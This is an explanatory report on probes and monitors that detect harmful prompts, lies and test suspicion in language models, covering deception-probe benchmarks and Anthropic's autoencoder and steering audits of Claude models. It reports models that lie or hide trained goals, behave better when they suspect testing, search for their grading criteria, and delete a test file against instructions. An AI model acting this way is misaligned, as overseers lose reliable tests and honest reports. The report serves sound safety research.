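The verdict changed between runs in only 0.076 percent of cases (about one in 1,300) for probes that read the last token of the prompt, and in 2.8 percent for probes that read the 20th token of the model's output. Most of the changes at the 20th token occurred because the two runs had generated different text. A small rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model produces, and the runs then continue differently. When only the batch size changed, two runs in one common 16-bit format were producing different tokens by the 20th token in 25 percent of cases.

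When the recorded tokens matched, only 0.12 to 0.15 percent of verdicts on generated text changed, but when they differed, 12.9 percent changed at the 20th token. In the more precise 32-bit format, changing the batch size didn't alter any of 201,960 verdicts.

Most of these verdict changes don't show up in accuracy, which moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average at the 20th token because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. The changes hardly affect a filter's total number of alarms, but they matter more to a user who appeals against a refusal, since a rerun may produce a different text and a different verdict. The operator should therefore keep the original text and score. Khatri also suggests using software that gives the same result for every batch size, or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed setup before applying the probe.

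These tasks are easier than detecting misuse, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. Production systems may also use much larger batches. But rounding is unlikely to explain the large changes after updates. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral weights on two types of processor, the false positive rate changed by at most about 0.3 percent of its value.

### What needs proving again

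Some claims about internal readings concern only one version of a model. If researchers show that Gemma 3 4B represents falsehood and impossibility in different directions, that finding still holds for Gemma 3 4B after a newer Gemma is released, and anyone with the old weights can check it again. A claim about the newer model needs a new experiment.

Researchers comparing versions of a model need separate error rates for each version, just as they do when comparing different models. Suppose they give the updated Mistral 7B only harmless prompts, and the probe flags 15.12 percent of them. If they apply the Rogan-Gladen correction with the error rates from before the update, they will estimate that about 37 percent of the prompts are harmful.

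A monitor's false positive rate can change when the model is updated, so measurements from before the update are no longer sufficient evidence. Duan recommends retesting probes after every fine-tuning and doing quick spot checks after quantisation. Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false positive rate after every update, at the threshold in use. Measuring the detection rate also requires labelled harmful prompts. If customers fine-tune their own versions, each version needs its own test.

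Rakuten avoids much of this work because its probe reads a separate Llama model, so an update to the outside company's model doesn't affect it. Google's and Anthropic's probes read the models that answer users. Both companies may well recalibrate their filters at every release, but the error rates Google published for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the flag rate Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 aren't evidence about the filters on later models.

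## Detecting deception with probes

Researchers have tried to detect lies from a model's activations because a lie may read exactly like an honest answer, whereas a security expert can usually recognise a request for help with a cyberattack from its text. A probe for lies could pick out suspicious transcripts for people to read. It could also support the much stronger claim that a model is honest, but no published test yet provides the evidence needed for that claim.

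### The same sentence under opposite instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, developed what is often called the Apollo probe, after Apollo Research. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe and described how it is trained. Each factual statement in the training data is used twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive. The researchers cut off the last five words of the statement and train the probe on the last five tokens of what remains. For example, from "The Earth takes about 365 days to travel once around the Sun", the model would receive only "The Earth takes about 365 days to".

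The answer has the same words whether or not the instruction asks for deception, so the probe has to use traces of the instruction in the activations. It may therefore learn to detect a request for deception rather than a lie.

The probe scores an answer by averaging its scores over all the answer's tokens, excluding any reasoning. The threshold is set to flag 1 percent of answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. In one test, the model acts as a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can lie. Another test set, Roleplaying, has the model play characters.

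Shire and Kim report that the original study distinguished deceptive answers from control answers with an AUROC above 0.998, and that the 1 percent threshold caught 96 percent of deceptive answers in one dataset. But Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96 percent detection rate on Roleplaying only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. When they set the threshold as the paper describes, detection fell to 73.2 percent.

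The code had set the threshold at the score that 1 percent of all Alpaca tokens exceeded, although the probe classifies whole answers. Suppose 980 harmless answers have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and 20 have five high-scoring tokens each. The high-scoring tokens make up only 0.05 percent of all tokens, so a threshold that 1 percent of tokens exceed will flag all 20 short answers, or 2 percent of the total. Detection fell after the correction, which could happen only if the corrected threshold was higher, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary answers. An effect like the one in this example may be the reason.

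### Why ordinary chat is an easy comparison

A lie about insider trading differs from an ordinary chat in many ways besides being a lie. It mentions trades and company rules, and the model is playing a part. A probe that reacts to any of these will separate the two very well. Here is an invented probe whose scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each group:

| Answers | Mean score | Flagged at a threshold set on chat | Flagged at a threshold set on honest traders |
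|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0 | 1% | about 0% |
| Honest answers about a trade | 3 | 75% | 1% |
| Lies about a trade | 4 | 95% | 9% |

The probe distinguishes deceptive answers from ordinary chat with an AUROC of 0.998 and detects 95 percent of the deceptive answers. The AUROC drops to 0.76 when the deceptive answers are compared with honest ones from the same trading scenario, and the same threshold flags three quarters of those honest answers.

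Real probes show a similar weakness. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, set thresholds that flagged 1 percent of the honest answers within each dataset. Across four models, the six detectors they tested this way caught at most 47 percent of the lies. In *Rift* (2026), by contrast, every lie follows an invitation to play a fiction game and every honest answer follows a short, direct question, and the paper acknowledges that its probe may have learned this difference in format.

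The false positive rate on ordinary chat is still useful to an operator who monitors all traffic, because it largely determines how many alarms reviewers receive. But judging whether a particular trading agent lied requires knowing how often the probe flags honest trading agents.

### Belief and intention are not in the text

Even the harder comparison requires someone to decide which answers are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't yet do this reliably for strategic deception, the most worrying kind. They define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. To apply the label, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Chughtai also worked on the Apollo deception probe.

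Smith and colleagues compare models to animals. A stick insect misleads predators simply by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and would play differently against someone who had seen the cards. Only the poker player deceives strategically, but a single observation may not reveal which kind of deception it is. Several common test cases are ambiguous in this way:

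| What the model does | Why it may not be strategic deception |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning, it answers wrongly whenever the user is called Alice | It may have learned a reflex |
| As a secret service agent, it tells the president that stolen documents are safe | It may be writing fiction |
| It gives a wrong answer to a user who says the right one will help build a bioweapon | It may be trying to refuse while obeying an instruction to reply with one letter |
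| Told that it is Qwen, Google's Gemini says that it is Qwen | The prompt may have changed its belief |

The secret service case comes from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded as if writing a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. In the bioweapon case, Gemma 3 27B frequently gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so it was probably not trying to fool the user.

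For the last case, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it could stop roleplaying. It almost always went back to calling itself Gemini in the MASK scenarios, and it also went back when the prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". It usually didn't when the prompt had plainly stated that it was Qwen. They conclude that the plain statement changed the model's belief. This is plausible, but "pretend" also implies that there is a role to drop, so a model that merely follows its instructions closely might behave the same way.

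Some labels are doubtful for simpler reasons. In another MASK scenario, a church assistant admits that there are rodents but makes up the claim that they stay well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the answer honest because it checks only whether the assistant admits the rodents. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the labels in a benchmark that uses questions about hazardous knowledge. The model's judgment differed from the label for 34 percent of the answers marked as lies and 13 percent of those marked as honest. The model can be wrong too, but nobody can measure a miss rate of a few percent with labels this uncertain.

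### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five workarounds, mostly by argument rather than experiment.

- **Detect known falsehoods instead of deception.** Researchers then don't have to establish an intention. They still have to establish a belief, and it is unclear whether a line in a roleplay counts as a falsehood.
- **Take the labels from the model's written reasoning.** A model that writes that it plans to mislead the user gives strong evidence. But these labels count all unwritten deception as honest, so a probe that only recognises words about deceit would score well.
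- **Fine-tune a model to hold a belief and hide it.** The training may produce only a reflex, so researchers have to check whether the belief is there, just as they would for any other model.
- **Study agents doing real work.** An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence than two contradictory statements. Real cases also have more possible explanations, such as a misunderstood instruction.
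- **Hope that probes trained on simple lies also work on strategic ones.** They may, but nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues consider these approaches valuable but insufficient. They suggest a test that needs no labelled lies. Two equally skilled models play a game in which lying sometimes helps a player win, and one of them receives the detector's readings. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector provides useful information. The detector could still succeed by detecting a player's role rather than lies, so the researchers would have to vary the game.

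### The negation test

An older objection is that probes may not even track whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested truth probes on negated sentences. As Al Zami and colleagues summarise this and later work, probes latched onto negation, and their rankings inverted when something that had gone along with truth in training went along with falsehood in the test. A small example shows how this can happen:

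| Statement | True? | Do the place names belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

If the training data contain only sentences like the first two, a probe can get them all right by learning the last column. It will then get every negated sentence wrong.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) replied in *Truth is Universal* that models do represent truth in a way that survives negation, but that a second direction gets mixed in. They describe the activation for a statement roughly as

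activation = average for the topic + t × a + t × p × b

where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector a represents truth in general, and b represents a part that changes sign with negation. On plain statements, true and false differ along a + b, so a probe that uses the difference between the two averages learns that direction. On negated statements they differ along a − b. The probe's separation there is proportional to

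(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

which is negative if b is longer than a. The probe then ranks false statements above true ones. Training on both kinds of sentence makes it possible to estimate a separately.

This explains the inversion and gives a remedy, but it answers the general objection less well, because researchers can balance only the misleading features they have thought of. A probe could also track what most people believe, which matches the truth in almost any list of simple facts. Even a probe that perfectly tracked truth would give the same reading for a lie and an honest mistake.

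### Liars' Bench and identical denials

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built a much broader test, *Liars' Bench*. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, which four open models wrote themselves. A lie here is a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Results use balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

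Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on opposite instructions scored close to 0.5 on most of the datasets at a threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary answers. A detector that guesses at random or never flags anything also scores 0.5.

In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered elsewhere. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. A similar probe on the middle layer ranked the answers well but flagged no lies at the 1 percent threshold.

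A high AUROC on this dataset can also be misleading. Of 139 lies by Llama, 125 were denials of knowledge, while most honest answers weren't. Flagging every such denial as a lie gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore isolated 190 answers that all read "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Detectors built by having models play honest and deceptive characters mostly did no better on these answers than random directions could, although one such detector did on one of the four models.

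They had more success with a direction meant to represent knowledge. They inserted the same denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The evidence that it represents knowledge is suggestive at best, because a text classifier could tell the two groups of training questions apart 95 percent of the time.

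Activations could provide information about these denials that an outside reader lacks. A language model acting as a judge was the strongest detector on Liars' Bench overall, but it couldn't detect these lies because the text doesn't show whether the model being judged has the answer.

### Results on newer models

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. On lies that a prompt had asked for or encouraged, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The results were much worse on 13 model organisms, which the researchers had trained to hide a behaviour or a belief, for example about the user's gender. Besides the Apollo probe, they tested a Did-You-Lie probe, which asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activation at its yes or no. A third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers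 to 50 unrelated questions. The median results were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes rank trained lies equally well, but at their thresholds they catch very different shares of them. If the false positive rate stayed at 1 percent, their balanced accuracies imply that the Apollo probe caught about 5 percent of trained lies and the Did-You-Lie probe about 31 percent. A language model judge that read the organisms' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers kept training examples only if the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

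*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a FAR.AI study, reports far better results in the same kind of setting. The researchers trained larger probes, which read several layers and many tokens, on 163,016 transcripts. Most of the training lies contradict something earlier in the transcript, so the labels don't depend on what a particular model believes. The probe usually scores the answer to a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" The researchers insert "Yes" and "No" in turn and use the difference between the two scores, which cancels out whatever the probe picks up from the rest of the conversation.

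In their most striking test, two model organisms both deny having the same hidden goal, and only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, the best probe separated the denials with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94 percent of the lies at a false positive rate of 3 percent. Better training data and a larger probe seem to help a lot, so Cooney and colleagues' negative results don't show that activations lack the information needed to detect lies. But the true and false denials come from differently trained models, so the probe may also respond to some other difference between the models.

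The probes also detected agents that secretly worked on a second task, with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks. The best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The probes' lead is small, but they need far less computation. The follow-up question also differed between the benchmarks. For the longer episodes, it had to ask directly about a "hidden side task" to avoid false alarms, and an operator may not know in advance what to ask about.

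Asking the model whether its answer is truthful can also work well. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), models that give false answers on censored topics were good at classifying their own answers as truthful or not. This method would fail on a model that continues to lie when questioned.

### Ranking transcripts and certifying a model

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that they will be one useful auditing tool among several, and the "strong hope" is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe can be good enough to help with an audit but nearly useless for establishing a model's beliefs with confidence.

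If 20 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, reviewers who read the 50 that a probe scores highest would find four or five of the 20, compared with one if they read 50 at random. This assumes normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.75, the median for both probes on trained lies. Because the reviewers judge each transcript themselves, a false alarm only takes up their time, and the probe is useful even if it detects general misbehaviour instead of lies.

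Now suppose a developer wants to claim that a model has no hidden goal because the probe stayed silent when the model denied having one. The probability that the model is lying after all is

(prior × miss rate) / (prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false positive rate))

where the prior is the probability before the test. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the same probe misses about 75 percent of lies. If the prior was 20 percent, silence lowers it only to about 17 percent. To bring it down to 5 percent, the developer would have to show that the miss rate is at most 20 percent. A lower false positive rate would barely help.

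Showing that a probe rarely misses deception takes more independent examples than it may seem. A thousand denials by one model organism may all repeat the same trained lie, so the alarm unit here is the model, not the transcript. If a probe had caught all 13 of Cooney and colleagues' organisms, the true miss rate could still be as high as 21 percent. This limit comes from the same calculation that gave the number of harmless tasks needed for a threshold. The 13 organisms have only seven different hidden behaviours among them and come from two closely related models. If they count as only seven independent cases, the limit rises to 35 percent.

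The 6 percent miss rate in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test would be low enough. With their false positive rate of 3 percent, a negative result would reduce a prior probability of 20 percent to about 1.5 percent. But that miss rate comes from one comparison between two model organisms. To use it as a bound, the developer would have to assume that a model which acquired a hidden goal by accident, and has reason to conceal it, produces the same signs as one that researchers trained to deny a goal.

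More organisms of the same kind wouldn't remove that assumption. To label an answer as a lie, researchers need some other evidence of the model's belief, such as its reasoning or its behaviour elsewhere. Their test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method has already exposed, and these are probably easier to detect than the rest. Cooney and colleagues suggest contests in which one team trains models to evade another team's detectors, though the team training the models would have far less computing power than the developers of the largest models. They also warn that a model could tell easily detected lies when it recognises a test and subtler ones after release. The measured miss rate would then apply only to tests.

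## Reading Claude's unspoken suspicion of being tested

A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass every test and still misbehave in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it believes are tests and in 10 percent of those it believes are real. If it recognises 80 percent of the tests, researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8 percent. In ordinary use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate will be close to 10 percent.

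Evaluation awareness is a model's representation that somebody is testing it, whether or not the model mentions the test. Futurism's *Out of Alignment* quotes Anthropic's admission that its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests as "tests of some kind". Such awareness can make training look more successful than it is. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* reports that a training method, deliberative alignment, substantially reduced scheming, but that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

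Researchers can count how often a model writes that a situation looks like a test. They use readings of its internal activations to look for suspicion that the model doesn't mention. A reading can serve as a lead to check, a measurement of how often suspicion occurs, or proof that it occurred in a particular case.

### A probe for test-like prompts

In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for this representation in Llama 3.3 70B. For their main probe, they asked the model whether it was being tested and supplied the answer, once as yes and once as no. They took the difference between the average activations for the two answers as the probe's direction.

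The probe separated testing from deployment with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction. But a probe that had learned only the difference between yes and no answers, without the context, reached 0.682. More than half of the main probe's improvement over chance may therefore have nothing to do with testing.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied the probe to deception test sets. It classified all the Insider Trading prompts and 81 percent of the Roleplaying prompts as test-like. The Apollo probe's published results come partly from test sets with the same names, so they may be based on lies told in situations that look artificial to the model.

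The exact percentages are less informative than they seem because they depend on a threshold that the researchers chose to maximise the detection rate minus the false positive rate. If the scores for test and deployment cases were normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with this AUROC would wrongly flag about a quarter of deployment cases at that threshold. The probe also reacted to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. It can help identify test sets that look artificial, but it does not measure how often the model suspects a test.

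### Turning an activation into words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built natural language autoencoders for several Claude models to describe their activations in words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Each autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

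An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the beginnings of many texts. The verbaliser learned to write each summary from the activation at the point where the text broke off, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this preparation, training repeats four steps:

1. The original model, which stays unchanged, reads a text and produces an activation.
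2. The verbaliser writes descriptions of the activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the rebuilding error, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error.

The error and the usual measure of success are

rebuilding error = average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation

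share of variance explained = 1 − rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activation

The autoencoder would explain 70 percent of the variance if its error were 0.15 and always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50. The summaries alone brought this share to 30–40 percent, and the joint training raised it to 60–80 percent.

For example, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a rabbit at the end of that line, before Claude had written the second. If the activation encodes the planned rhyme, a description that names the rabbit should lead to a better reconstruction than one that mentions only a poem, so training favours the description that names the rabbit.

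### Why a good reconstruction can come from false words

The rebuilding error doesn't measure whether a description is true. In principle, the two copies could develop a code that humans can't read. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the reconstructions depend on the ordinary meaning of the words.

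The descriptions can still contain false statements, because a few correct ones may be enough for a good reconstruction. In the couplet example, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the text didn't mention.

The researchers had a language model compare such claims with the original texts. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly the same during training even though the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true.

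We can't look up whether Claude represented a conversation as a test, the way we can check a supposed quotation against the text. Repetition also gives less protection here, because a verbaliser that tends to mention testing whenever an activation encodes an exam-style question could make the same mistake at every token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser may infer things the activation doesn't contain. It is a full language model, so it can guess much more than a linear probe can.

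### Flags on 26 percent of coding problems and under 1 percent of conversations

To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe each activation. Another language model then graded whether each description referred to a test. One such description was enough to mark the whole transcript as aware. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives these rates for Claude Opus 4.6:

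| Transcripts | Share marked as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real claude.ai use, from users who had opted in to training | under 1% |

The rate for real use provides a check on false mentions of testing. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 percent of them. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 percent of the descriptions from ordinary conversations, about 78 percent of those conversations would contain at least one flag. The actual rate is low enough that, if errors are independent, the verbaliser and grader together produce a false mention of testing in fewer than about one description in 5,000.

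A flag on a real conversation isn't necessarily an error, because Claude can represent a real conversation as a test. But as with Anthropic's weapons filter, the false positive rate can't be higher than the flag rate, which is about 1 percent for ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found low rates in real traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts. This traffic is a better comparison for safety tests, which often contain similar requests.

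Neither comparison shows how often the method would wrongly flag coding problems. SWE-bench problems have a recognisable format, which the verbaliser may have learned in its own training. The grader counted one description, "Consistent with swebench task format", as showing awareness of being tested. Claude may well have represented that problem as part of a test, but the verbaliser may instead have recognised a typical bug report and added the benchmark's name itself.

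Anthropic employees' sessions with the coding tool Claude Code are a closer match. The method flagged two of 50 (4 percent), both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. Excluding those two, zero flags in 48 is still compatible with a rate of up to about 6 percent. The gap between this rate and the benchmark's 26 percent is too large to be chance alone, but the benchmark's format could explain part of it. A better control would use new bug reports from the same software projects, in the same format but absent from any benchmark.

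The method also misses cases where Claude suspects a test. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Claude mentioned that it might be in a test more often than the method detected this suspicion. A sample of fifty tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks didn't mention a test, so taking more samples would not solve the whole problem.

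The result also depends on how many tokens researchers sample from each transcript. If flags were independent and equally likely in every transcript, the 26 percent would fall to about 6 percent with ten tokens and rise to about 45 percent with 100. Real flags probably cluster, which would make the change smaller. Without a known detection rate, researchers can't apply the Rogan-Gladen correction either.

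Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their choice of 50 tokens arbitrary and recommend using the rates only for comparisons. The 26 percent figure can therefore help show whether a rewritten test arouses less suspicion than the original, but it doesn't show that Claude suspected a test in 26 percent of cases.

### Checking the descriptions by other means

Nobody can observe Claude's belief directly, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a casual request from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be chance. We would expect this result if the method tracks suspicion, but we would expect it equally if the verbaliser merely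 detects exam formats.

Steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations while the model runs, avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged. For its February 2026 audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic computed vectors from the difference between prompts that announce a test and matched prompts that don't. In one experiment, adding such a vector raised the measured awareness of being tested on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered that measure on all six.

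This shows that the verbaliser responds to a change in the activations and not only to the prompt. It is weaker evidence about unsteered transcripts, because the researchers added a signal for testing to the activations that the verbaliser reads, and it isn't surprising that the descriptions then mention testing. The verbaliser may still mention testing in response to other signals when no testing signal is present.

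The researchers can also edit a description and see whether Claude's behaviour changes. They rebuild activations from the original and the edited description and use the difference for steering:

direction = activation from edited description − activation from original description

new activation = old activation + α × length of old activation × direction / length of direction

where α sets the strength. In the couplet, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". At a sufficient strength, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", but the steering succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the original activation entirely with the rebuilt one didn't change the rhyme, so the reconstruction may lack something that matters for Claude's behaviour.

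Another experiment gives better evidence, because the researchers didn't insert the answer they hoped to see. The system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) said that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Claude with the difference between the original and edited versions, it gave more odd numbers than when steered with a random vector. This suggests that the descriptions captured something Claude used to choose its answer. However, the setting is artificial, and the original behaviour doesn't appear to be reproducible through Anthropic's public interface.

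Both experiments make the method more credible in general, but neither tests a claim that Claude suspected an evaluation. Researchers could instead ask Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the autoencoder because the question may lead Claude to notice clues it had missed, and because Claude might not answer honestly. The verbaliser has the first problem too, to some extent, because it can draw its own conclusions from an activation even though it sees only one and not the whole transcript.

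The most convincing check came from the training data rather than from activations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the switch, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The researchers used the descriptions only to decide where to look, so the descriptions would have been useful even if most of their details had been wrong.

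### Using features to choose transcripts

Anthropic also used sparse autoencoder features to select transcripts for review during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, because training produces far more transcripts than people can read. According to the model's April 2026 system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic first identified features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and distress. It then recorded each feature's highest activation in a sample of transcripts and flagged the transcripts in which a feature reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

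Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading or writing fiction about deceit. People read the most worrying groups. In one transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score and found them. A "strategic manipulation" feature became active during the search.

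The threshold fixes roughly how many transcripts each feature flags, so the flag rate doesn't measure how common misconduct is. If training transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature flags about 1 percent of them even if none contains misconduct. Twenty independent features would together flag about 18 percent. This rate is acceptable because a false alarm adds only some sorting and reading, and the transcript itself shows what the model did.

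Feature names matter more when Anthropic draws conclusions about motives. In another case, the model had to delete files but had no tool for it because of a mistake in the training setup. It emptied the files instead, and a feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The transcript shows that the model worked around the missing tool, but readers have to trust the feature's name to conclude that the model represented this as wrong.

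The features and the verbaliser's descriptions don't always match. In one training task, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any. The descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10 percent of tokens, but no feature for a grader was active. Anthropic trusts the descriptions and suspects that its sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That is possible, but the verbaliser could also have inferred a grader from the context, because the system prompt tied most of the reward to making the failing tests pass.

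### Suppressing the representation of a test

In the same system card, Anthropic also measured evaluation awareness in its automated audits, in which another model leads Mythos Preview through invented situations. Anthropic removed transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned testing, then used the verbaliser to read the activation just before each of Mythos Preview's turns.

The rate depends heavily on whether turns or conversations are counted. The model showed awareness of being tested in 7.6 percent of turns, mostly without mentioning it, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. But unspoken awareness appeared at least once in 28.7 percent of conversations. In real Claude Code sessions, the method flagged seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3 percent. Those turns came from at most seven of the 465 sessions, or 1.5 percent. The gap between the tests and the real sessions is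 large by either count, though Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

A linear probe for evaluation awareness correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results, so at least one of them is inaccurate or they measure different things. The system card gives four examples that both methods flagged. These are stronger evidence of evaluation awareness than a flag from one method, but they don't make the 7.6 percent figure more accurate.

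To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it in an early version of the model. It subtracted vectors for the concepts of recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It also steered with vectors for irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, to check whether any change in behaviour came merely from disturbing the activations.

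Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted help with something harmful. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

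This is the strongest evidence in the system card, but it supports only a limited conclusion. It shows that subtracting the directions affects behaviour, and the comparison with random vectors makes it unlikely that the effect comes from a general disturbance. But a direction for "this is a test" may overlap with one for "this person is trying to trick me". Subtracting it could make the model more trusting towards malicious users even if suspicion of a test had played no part in its refusals. The increase in misuse fits this explanation too.

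The experiment also can't show exactly how the model would behave if it never suspected a test. Anthropic used about the greatest strength that didn't produce strange outputs, and some awareness may have remained. The model's scores showed no obvious difference in scenarios with especially high awareness, which is some evidence that awareness matters little. But those scenarios also differed in content, which could have hidden an effect.

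### From rates to case studies

In its June 2026 summary for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic still called the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". For the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card of 1 September 2026, Anthropic had a Claude-based investigator with a natural language autoencoder read transcripts and look for differences between the model's internal representations and its words. Anthropic had used the same kind of investigator for Claude Opus 5 in July. The card's section on the model's internals, which describes this work, gives no awareness rates and reports no suppression experiment.

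The order of the steps has also changed. For Mythos Preview, features picked out training transcripts, and readers then judged the behaviour. For Mythos 5.1, behavioural monitoring flagged transcripts as concerning, and the investigator then looked for possible motives. Claude grouped the findings and people reviewed them. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model. Because the newer method selects transcripts for concerning behaviour, it can't show how often unspoken awareness occurs, and it can miss a model that hides a problem behind good behaviour.

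Anthropic's wording has become more confident in places. In April, it defined hidden awareness as cases in which internal methods "suggest" that the model thinks it is in an evaluation. In its September list of findings, it stated outright that "the model thinks it is being evaluated, never says so, and behaves well anyway". In the detailed examples, it again wrote only that the descriptions "suggested" this.

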